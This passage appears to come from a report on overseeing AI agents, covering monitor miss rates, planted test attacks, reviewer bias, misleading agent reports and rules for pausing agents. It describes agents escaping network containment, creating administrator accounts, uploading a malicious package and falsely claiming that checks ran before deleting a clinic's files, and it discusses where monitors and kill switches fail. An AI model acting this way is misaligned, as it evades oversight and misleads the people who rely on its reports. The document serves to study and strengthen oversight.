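Let p be the share of unflagged actions that are harmful. The chance that n random actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is therefore the one at which the chance is exactly 5%:

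```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n          (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

If the team reads a random sample of 1,000 actions and finds no harmful ones, the rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a day's million actions. The monitor in the worked example misses one harmful action a day, or one in a million. To show with a random sample that the rate is no higher than that, the team would have to read three million actions without finding a harmful one, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. These figures assume that readers recognise every harmful action they see.

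Random samples are a poor way to measure detection even when problems are much more common. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 pieces of work that include 20 defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so missing one lowers the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests drawing 40 routine items, 40 borderline ones and 40 defects, then weighting the results by how common each group is. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the 40 routine items, that represents about 24 of the 950 routine items in the full set. This method requires 40 known defects, however, and few companies have 40 known cases of serious misconduct by their agents.

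Reading unflagged actions is still worthwhile because it can reveal a whole category of actions that the monitor fails to flag. A team can improve its chances of finding missed actions by reading more from high-risk work or more that the monitor nearly flagged. But no sample small enough for people to review can rule out rare misses.

An automated search can cover every transcript instead of a sample, but it can still miss things. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. People would have needed about 770,000 hours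 to read those at five minutes each.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than a clean sample of 1,000, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that finds only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search.

### Planting cases with a known answer

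A company can measure what a monitor misses by planting harmful cases and counting how many the monitor catches. The 3/n rule still applies, but n is now the number of harmful cases instead of ordinary actions. If the monitor catches all 100 planted cases, the company can be reasonably sure that the monitor misses no more than about 3% of cases like them. If 10 in every million actions are harmful, a random sample would need about 10 million actions to include 100 harmful ones. By planting two cases a day, the company would have 100 in 50 days.

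METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR gave agents a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one and had another model, the monitor, review their actions for signs of a second goal. Since METR knew which runs contained a side task, it could measure how often the monitor noticed. Detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents should therefore retest its monitor, even if the monitor has not changed.

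Companies usually test monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to show the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. In a 2026 fellowship study, GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such tests of their offline monitoring. It said neither had given enough information for an outsider to judge how well the monitoring worked.

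Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. In the worked example, a company reporting this way would give a detection rate of 90%, although only 85.5% of harmful actions reach a reviewer. It would still report 90% if the filter discarded half the real flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The objection seems right, since a monitor is most useful for cases employees overlook.

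GovAI wants companies to report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could multiply the three to estimate how often an attack leads to a response. Suppose a company monitors half of its agents' activity, 85.5% of attacks in that half reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those:

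```
0.50 × 0.855 × 0.90 ≈ 0.38
```

A company with these figures could accurately advertise a monitor that catches 90% of attacks, even though only 38% of attacks would lead to a response. Some responses might come too late to prevent any harm, so outsiders would also need to know the detection delay, which GovAI wants companies to publish.

These figures require a test of the whole system, and companies have often tested only parts. In an April correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that it had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring, not the full system. Anthropic did include human judgement when it tested a different process, the audit it runs before releasing a model. It trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, mixed them with two normal ones, and asked a human auditor working with an automated agent to tell which were which.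 Without the normal models, an auditor who accused every model would get a perfect score. Anthropic did not train the sabotaging models to hide, so the test covers only basic cases.

When staff plant a test case in a review queue, they should insert an invented transcript rather than have an agent do something harmful. One person outside the review team should know about it in case a reviewer starts shutting down real systems. The company should leave planted cases out of its precision figures and keep some of them from the engineers who tune the monitor, since a monitor tuned on the test cases will do better on them than on new ones.

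GovAI's remaining recommendation, that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, is the hardest to follow, because nobody knows what the next real attack will look like. Replaying past incidents helps a little. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on its own incidents, they caught all but the one it considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, so a company that tested only one type of monitor would misjudge the other.

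Anthropic also admits that before these incidents it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Staff can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. A clean sample of unflagged work proves little, but the best reason to keep reading some is that a reader may notice something nobody thought to plant.

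## Whether reviewers can judge what they are shown

Even with enough reviewers for its queue, a company may gain little if their verdicts are no better than the monitor's. In an experiment that allows a rough test of this, Anthropic gave the same 1,053 dangerous commands to paid testers and to an automated check. The check let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those. Having a person review the commands that passed the check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

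Those testers saw ordinary permission prompts, whereas a reviewer who opens a flag knows that something may be wrong. Even so, the reviewer may still judge it wrongly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. For one group, an AI reviewer handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Blocking everything the AI reviewer passed on would have stopped more overreach, but also three actions the task required.

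Yan counts these approvals as failures, which is a little harsh. The participants were playing the person whose money and messages were at stake, and that person may decide to buy the insurance after all. A security reviewer doesn't have the same freedom to approve actions that affect a customer's files.

Human verdicts probably add most when the reviewer has information the monitor lacks. In the deletion record, Brandt knew that the hosting company had promised to keep the clinic's X-rays for ten years. A reviewer who has only the monitor's summary can do little more than agree with it or guess.

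### Deference, fatigue and lost practice

Research on people who supervise machines began long before AI agents existed, and one of its main findings is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise protected them only partly. In a review queue, the monitor's summary and severity level could influence reviewers in the same way.

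Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts, most of which need no action. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied it in 2017 among 112 primary care clinicians who received computer reminders about their patients. With each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient made this worse, but the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a new kind of alert. The study measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they judged them correctly, so it can't show how many good reminders they ignored. It suggests that merging repeated flags would help reviewers.

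Automation bias leads reviewers to confirm false flags, and alarm fatigue leads them to dismiss real ones. In the earlier example of a queue with 111 false flags for every real one, a reviewer who marked every flag as false would be right more than 99% of the time.

The concern about lost skill goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Machines take over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leave them the emergencies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents do the same to the people who oversee them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and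 22.4% after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Engineers who stop writing scripts could plausibly get worse at spotting bad ones, but this is unproven.

### What an approval rate proves

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is weak evidence of how well they judge the prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10 and 20 harmless ones, while a careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user probably approves all 10 dangerous prompts.

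An approval also doesn't show that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Products that learn from past approvals when to stop asking may therefore widen an agent's permissions based on approvals that don't reflect trust.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given them enough information to decide.

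Anthropic also compared outcomes among sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Harm is a better measure of how well approval works than the number of clicks, but users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

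### Experiments with people who oversee agents

Several experiments from 2026 measured how many of an agent's mistakes people caught. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), researchers simulated an attack on the agents that made them work against their own users.

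| Experiment | People | What they did | Problems they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Approved a coding agent's commands, one of them dangerous | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | Supervised an agent's emails, travel and purchases | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Checked an agent's code and fixed any hidden defect | 39% |
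| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees | Judged whether a web agent's answer was right | 39% to 65% of wrong answers, depending on the display |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people | Did everyday and professional tasks with a compromised agent | 8.6% of people noticed |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed in difficulty and in how much reason people had to be suspicious. Participants in Li and colleagues' study, for example, were trying to finish a job and had no warning of an attack.

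Dissanayake and colleagues give the most detail on how people miss defects. Each participant worked on two tasks in which the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of 71 attempts, so most misses did not come from skipping the review. In 23 attempts, however, their own checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 attempts, recognised it in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

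In 79% of their misses, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a company can't rely on its reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look. Programming skill was a better guide, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the gain may have come from practice. Participants did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing the agent fail openly also helped, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people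 contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognised 39% of an agent's wrong answers when shown a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to the process. The tasks differed between displays, which may account for part of the gap. The researchers then built a fuller interface around the list and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

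Yan let one group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about and blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected already. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but the result does not support the idea that writing rules makes people more vigilant.

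*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of oversight strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. Changing when people step in may therefore limit the number of bad actions they face more than it improves their judgement.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

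Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the requirement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and cited evidence that people oversee algorithms badly, both accepting wrong advice and overriding good advice. The policies still make the algorithms look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool that it would otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who had the final say, although that person was never able to correct the tool's mistakes.

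The argument also applies to agents. Suppose the hosting company gives an agent permission to delete customers' files and assures the customers that an engineer reviews every flag, but the engineer has five minutes per flag and sees only the monitor's summary. The assurance makes the permission easier to grant, and if the agent deletes the clinic's X-rays, management can blame the engineer who cleared the flag. Whether the engineer should answer for the loss is a question of responsibility, but the review was weak protection from the start.

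*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, effective oversight requires someone to know what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time. An individual user can seldom do all four, so Passi and Singh want organisations to stop treating oversight as the user's burden.

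The best reply to Green is to accept the evidence but deny that it discredits human review in general. How well people perform depends heavily on their conditions, as the gains from feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggest. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions that got past every other safeguard prevents losses, and removing that reviewer would not make the agent any safer. Reviewers can also call the clinic or read the contract, which a monitor may be unable to do.

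This reply holds only for review that somebody has tested. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the algorithm. The two positions differ over what the company would do without the reviewer. If it would give the agent the same permissions anyway, even a mediocre reviewer helps. If it lets the agent delete files because there is a reviewer, that reviewer has to be good enough to offset the extra risk, and a catch rate of 13.6% would not be enough.

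### What the reviewer sees

Poor review can also be the fault of the screen. Jarmak notes that a reviewer may seem ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence. A company can show its reviewers four kinds of material:

| Material | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's summary | Finding the suspicious step quickly | Reviewers may adopt its verdict along with its mistakes |
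| The agent's explanation | Learning what the agent was trying to do | It omits most actions and may report checks that never ran |
| The raw log | Checking which commands ran, and in what order | It is long, and a missing step is easy to overlook |
| Independent evidence of the effect | Checking what actually changed | It exists only where another system keeps records, and it gives no reasons |

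The agent's explanation is the easiest material to read but contains the least information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of thousands of real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but these reports were also less faithful when an agent had departed from its plan, which is when accuracy matters more. In those cases, the report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions the agent had taken. A reviewer who compares the plan with the report may therefore find that they agree, even though the agent did something else.

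The monitor's summary can have the same faults if it is based on the agent's words. Raw commands are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a script. The command looks routine, but the user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a command like this on a single line.

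An invented case shows how the materials can conflict. The hosting company has asked an agent to delete archives that have a complete backup. The monitor flags the first deletion and pauses the agent, which has 11 more archives to go. The agent explains: "I deleted xrays-2021.zip only after confirming that the backup is complete. The checksums match, and the file can be restored for 30 days." A checksum is a short fingerprint that people use to check that two files are identical. The records are as follows:

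| Time | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Listed the names of files in the backup folder, including xrays-2021.zip | Agent software |
| 14:02:30 | Searched the backup instructions for "checksum" and found the command for comparing files | Agent software |
| 14:02:41 | Deleted /exports/clinic-114/xrays-2021.zip | Agent software |
| 14:02:42 | Moved a 38 GB file to the recycling area for 30 days | Storage service |
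| 3 October | Upload of xrays-2021.zip stopped at 12 GB | Backup service |

The explanation is persuasive because it mentions the right precaution and gives a specific result, and because the part about restoring the file is true. But the agent only looked up the command that compares files and never ran it. From the log alone, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the backup was complete anyway, but the backup service's entry shows that it was not. The reviewer should restore the file and keep the agent away from the other 11 archives.

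Each entry in the agent's log looks sensible, so someone who reads the whole log could easily approve the deletion without noticing that no entry shows the checksums being compared. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same pattern in a real session, in which an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only run text searches. This may well not have been deliberate deception. They suggest that interfaces mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. In the invented case, a warning would appear beside "the checksums match", and the reviewer could find the fault in a minute.

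The order of the material also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the software's own warning before the agent's description, because a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. Evidence from other systems should come next, with a link to the full log. *HANSEL* (2026) picked out the pages that supported a web agent's answer and let people explore them, which cut the material by 54%. In a study with 14 people, this made checking more efficient. The selection was imperfect, so reviewers would still need access to the rest.

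### Which remedies are worth the cost

To reduce automation bias, a company can ask for the reviewer's verdict before revealing the monitor's. Reviewers would still know that the item came from a queue of flags, so the company should mix in some unflagged trajectories. Reviewers should then see the monitor's verdict, since it may contain something they missed, and the log should keep their answers from before and after they saw it. If reviewers nearly always change their answer to match the monitor's, they are adding little. None of the experiments above tested this remedy on agents, so the evidence for it comes from studies such as the one with radiologists. It adds little work, though, as long as reviewers have the evidence to form their own view.

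A second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers made independent errors, because some overreach gets past almost everyone. People who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment let through 40% of the overreach. If two of them made independent errors and either could refuse an action, they would let through 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%. But participants approved a needless call to the airport 88% of the time, so two of them would both approve it 78% of the time. If we use each action's own approval rate instead of the average, the pair would let through about 20% of the overreach. They would also complete fewer of the required actions, about 89% instead of 94%. A second reviewer makes most sense for irreversible actions, and should work from different evidence, because two people who read the same misleading explanation will probably make the same mistake.

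Companies use planted cases to test monitors, and can use them to test and train reviewers too. The gain in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round suggests that reviewers should see their results soon afterward, along with the evidence that would have exposed each miss. The effect may fade fast, so a few cases every week are probably better than an annual exercise. Companies should be careful about using the scores to judge individuals, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted cases could have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. Planting too many cases may also teach reviewers to reject everything, so companies have to track false alarms.

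Limits on workload are necessary but won't help much on their own. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts can prevent the later decline but not these early misses. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulations that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The choice of agent also affects the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with nearly the same accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

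More time to investigate looks like the most useful of these remedies, provided that reviewers can run their own checks. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the figures don't prove that a slower reviewer would catch more. But people who caught a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

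In the earlier example of a filtered queue, spending 20 minutes per flag instead of five would raise the daily review time from 2.4 hours to almost ten, which two reviewers could manage. Reviewing the unfiltered queue at that pace would take 336 hours a day. A company that doesn't have the time should improve its filter or give its agents fewer permissions, rather than ask for faster verdicts. The agent must also stay paused while a reviewer examines a dangerous flag, and somebody must have the authority to keep it paused.

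## Deciding who may stop or restart an agent

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders established what the agents were doing and still advised that the run did not have to stop. So judging a flag correctly doesn't determine what happens to the agent. After a serious flag, people have to decide whether it is real, whether to pause the agent, how far to contain the damage, and when the agent may restart. One person often makes all four decisions in a single conversation, although they require different knowledge and some must be made faster than others.

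### Four decisions after a flag

Someone has to decide whether to pause an agent before knowing whether a flag points to a real problem, because finding out may take a day. When a pause causes little disruption and the possible loss is large, pausing can be right even if there is only a 1% chance that the problem is real, so a pause that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been a good decision. If a company forbids pausing until the reviewer has reached a verdict, the agent keeps running throughout the review.

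Containing an agent means dealing with what it has left behind and what it can still reach. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods that its models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Those accounts would have remained if responders had only ended the test runs. Later that day, responders cut off most of the research environment's network access, and by 23 July they had locked down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models involved. Each step further limited what the agents could do, and the broader steps also interrupted colleagues who had nothing to do with the incident.

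The decision to restart an agent depends on whether the cause of the fault is gone, which may be unclear long after everyone agrees that the flag was real. Suppose the hosting company's clean-up agent is paused, each day without it costs $300 in manual work, and a repeat of the fault would cost $100,000. If another day of investigation would cut the chance of a repeat from 2% to 0.5%, it would save $1,500 on average, which is more than the $300 it costs. If the day after that would only cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would save $100, so the company should restart the agent instead. The agent's team will tend to restart too early because it pays the $300 every day, while the clinic would bear much of the $100,000.

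### Who is in a position to decide

The candidates differ in what they know, how fast they can act, and how much they want the work to continue.

| Candidate | What they know best | Time to act | Interest in the work continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | What they asked for | Minutes, if they are at the keyboard | Strong |
| The team running the work | What a normal run looks like | Minutes in working hours | Strong |
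| On-call security staff | Credentials, networks and signs of intrusion | Minutes, day and night | Weak |
| A safety team | How models misbehave and what they may have learned | Hours, unless the team has its own on-call rota | Weak |
| Executives or a board committee | The cost to the company and its duties to others | Hours to weeks | Mixed |
| An automatic rule | Only what engineers anticipated | Seconds | None, though whoever set its threshold may have one |

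A reviewer should ask the user and the team running the work about a strange action, because they can often explain it at once. But they should not be the only ones who decide whether the agent continues. OpenAI's session monitor lets the user decide whether a paused session resumes, which is reasonable when the user owns everything at stake. If the agent is deleting the clinic's files, Moreau, the engineer who set the task, can help explain what happened but is poorly placed to decide whether the agent should resume.

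People can want an agent's work to continue in good faith. Those who rely on it every day will feel the disruption of a pause immediately, and may never meet anyone the agent harms. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved" internal system for more testing, even though this disrupted its own work. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that it was bad news that this counted as good news.

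On-call security staff have less reason to keep the agent running and are available when something goes wrong. But they may recognise a compromised server and still miss a model that has learned to compromise servers. A safety team is more likely to notice such a model, so it should have a say in the restart. Executives are too slow to order most pauses, but they are better placed to decide on a long shutdown, which may break promises to customers.

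A pause and a restart also need different voting rules. Suppose three people receive an alert about a real problem, and each independently has a 70% chance of deciding that the agent should stop:

```
any one of them may pause:    1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%
all three must agree:         0.7³     ≈ 34%
```

If any one of three people can pause the agent, and each would wrongly pause it on 5% of false alerts, about 14% of false alerts will cause a needless pause. That is usually acceptable. For a restart, it is better to require all three to approve, because if each has a 70% chance of noticing that the fault is still there, all three will miss it only about 3% of the time. Both rules help less in practice, because the three people's errors are rarely independent.

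If three people have the right to pause an agent, each may wait for the others to do it. The company should therefore make one named person responsible for deciding whether to pause it, and let the other two pause it without that person's permission.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI already had separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the AI safety plan. Once staff identify a potential incident, they assess whether it qualifies, determine its severity, and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams investigate and contain it if necessary. The summary doesn't specify which team makes the final decision, and either plan could have covered agents leaving each other notes in a package store.

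The rules OpenAI announced in August are more specific about time. They allow 30 minutes to alert staff and, for the most severe alerts, another 30 to either show conclusively that the flag is false or pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before a human response, from probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation. OpenAI also gives the people it pages the authority to end the experiments concerned, whereas the responders in June only "advised".

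Some of the rules were still plans in August, and OpenAI has since put others into effect:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing | A goal since August |
| Page the safety, security and research teams at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force since August |
| Let the people paged end the experiment | In force since August |
| Pause unless the teams establish a false positive within 30 minutes | In force since August, as an expectation of staff |
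| Halt any research workload from one central system | In development in August, in force by November |
| Stop the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | In force by November |
| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page | In development in August |
| Define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause, isolate, notify outsiders or approve restoration | Planned in August |

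OpenAI's technical report puts the last two under the heading "Changes made", although it describes both as work still to be finished.

### How a default to pause moves the burden of proof

A default to pause is a rule that an agent's activity stops unless reviewers clear the flag within a set time. Under this rule, anyone who wants the agent to continue has to show that it is safe, whereas otherwise anyone who wants to stop it would have to show that it is dangerous.

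The two rules differ in how they treat flags that nobody can resolve quickly. Suppose that after 30 minutes the teams have shown 60 of 100 flags to be false and 10 to be real, and remain unsure about 30. If they had to prove danger first, they would stop 10 runs, but under OpenAI's rule they stop 40. If one in 20 of the unresolved flags is real, the 30 extra pauses catch 1.5 harmful runs on average and interrupt 28.5 acceptable ones. The rule is then worthwhile if a harmful run left alone does more than 19 times as much damage as a needless pause. That threshold is $380 if a pause costs $20, and $950,000 if pausing a huge experiment costs $50,000. An intrusion into another company could plausibly cause more than $950,000 in damage.

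The rule depends heavily on what responders accept as conclusive. Fortune (2026) reports that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives, and that OpenAI says it designed its training to make hidden intentions less likely. A responder who clears a flag because the agent's reasoning sounds innocent has not met the standard. Disagreement also seems to be a reason to pause under the rule, since a flag is hardly a conclusive false positive while the security team still suspects a real problem. OpenAI does not say this explicitly in its description of the rule.

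The August rule also doesn't cover cases where nobody responds. A responder who is unsure must pause the run, but if all the responders are asleep, nobody pauses it. Automatic termination would stop the run in that case.

### An escape in September

An incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new safeguards. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent in training used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

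If the 30-minute rule applied, the stop came more than an hour and a half late. Detection and review were fast, so the delay came between human review and the end of the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. Even responders with full authority to stop a run can be unable to do so if the tool they depend on fails.

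Jarmak's book on coding agents distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. A review is advisory if the agent can still proceed after a reviewer records a rejection. An effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to a mechanism that changes what the agent can do next. Jarmak recommends testing such a gate with a failure experiment. Here, responders would regularly order a stop and measure how long the agents keep working.

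By November OpenAI had a central stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher never wrote a stop function into an experiment. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to stored permission checks and reports that OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The agent in the earlier example does $25,000 of harm an hour, so it would do about $240 of harm if stopped after 35 seconds and $62,500 if stopped after two and a half hours.

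OpenAI has built its infrastructure so that model output also stops if Control Room itself fails. It accepts that a fault in this one system may halt a great deal of legitimate research.

Halting a model's output may not stop programs the agent started earlier, and another agent may continue the same job. Jarmak describes a worker that has lost its authority but has never been told, so it keeps sending commands in good order. The remedy is to number each handover of a job and have the protected system check the number. If the hosting company reassigned a deletion job from agent 1 to agent 2, the storage service would refuse any command carrying agent 1's old number, even if nobody could find agent 1.

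### Approving a restart

OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July after one server was repaired, and the company has not named who approved this. It was much more careful after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused frontier model runs in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code and then examined each workload individually. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the new environments.

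Restarting one workload at a time lets people demand more evidence for riskier work. OpenAI did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber evaluations. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The hosting company could likewise restart its clean-up agent on one folder before giving it access to the whole disk.

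The September escape led to another pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, found the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers. During the pause it published a paper on safety documentation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

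Such a requirement would extend the burden of proof to training runs that no monitor has flagged. But the people who want a run to continue would probably write much of the case for continuing it, so the value of that case would depend on who could reject it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deploying powerful models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If restarts work the same way, the safety group can object to one but cannot prevent it. In August OpenAI said it still had to clarify decision rights, including who approves restoration.

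A board committee is the most independent of these bodies, but it knows little about individual workloads and meets too rarely to clear each one to restart. It could reasonably approve the return of a whole family of models after a serious incident and leave individual restarts to a safety team with a veto.

### What other developers have committed to

AI developers' best-known promises to stop are in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment if a company's safeguards are insufficient for the risks. Executives can weigh test results for weeks before making that decision. The conditions don't cover whether an engineer should stop a particular agent tonight.

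Even these promises can change. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026. Anthropic was later stricter with running agents in one respect, because the classifier it built for its cybersecurity evaluations in August ends the task before alerting anyone. The first pause therefore needs no human decision.

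Outside suppliers complicate decisions about who may stop an agent. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an independent testing company had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's incidents also involved a supplier's test environment. In such cases the supplier may see the problem first, while the developer controls the model. Their contract should let either of them stop the test without the other's consent, and it should specify who is on call at night.

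### Why authority should come first

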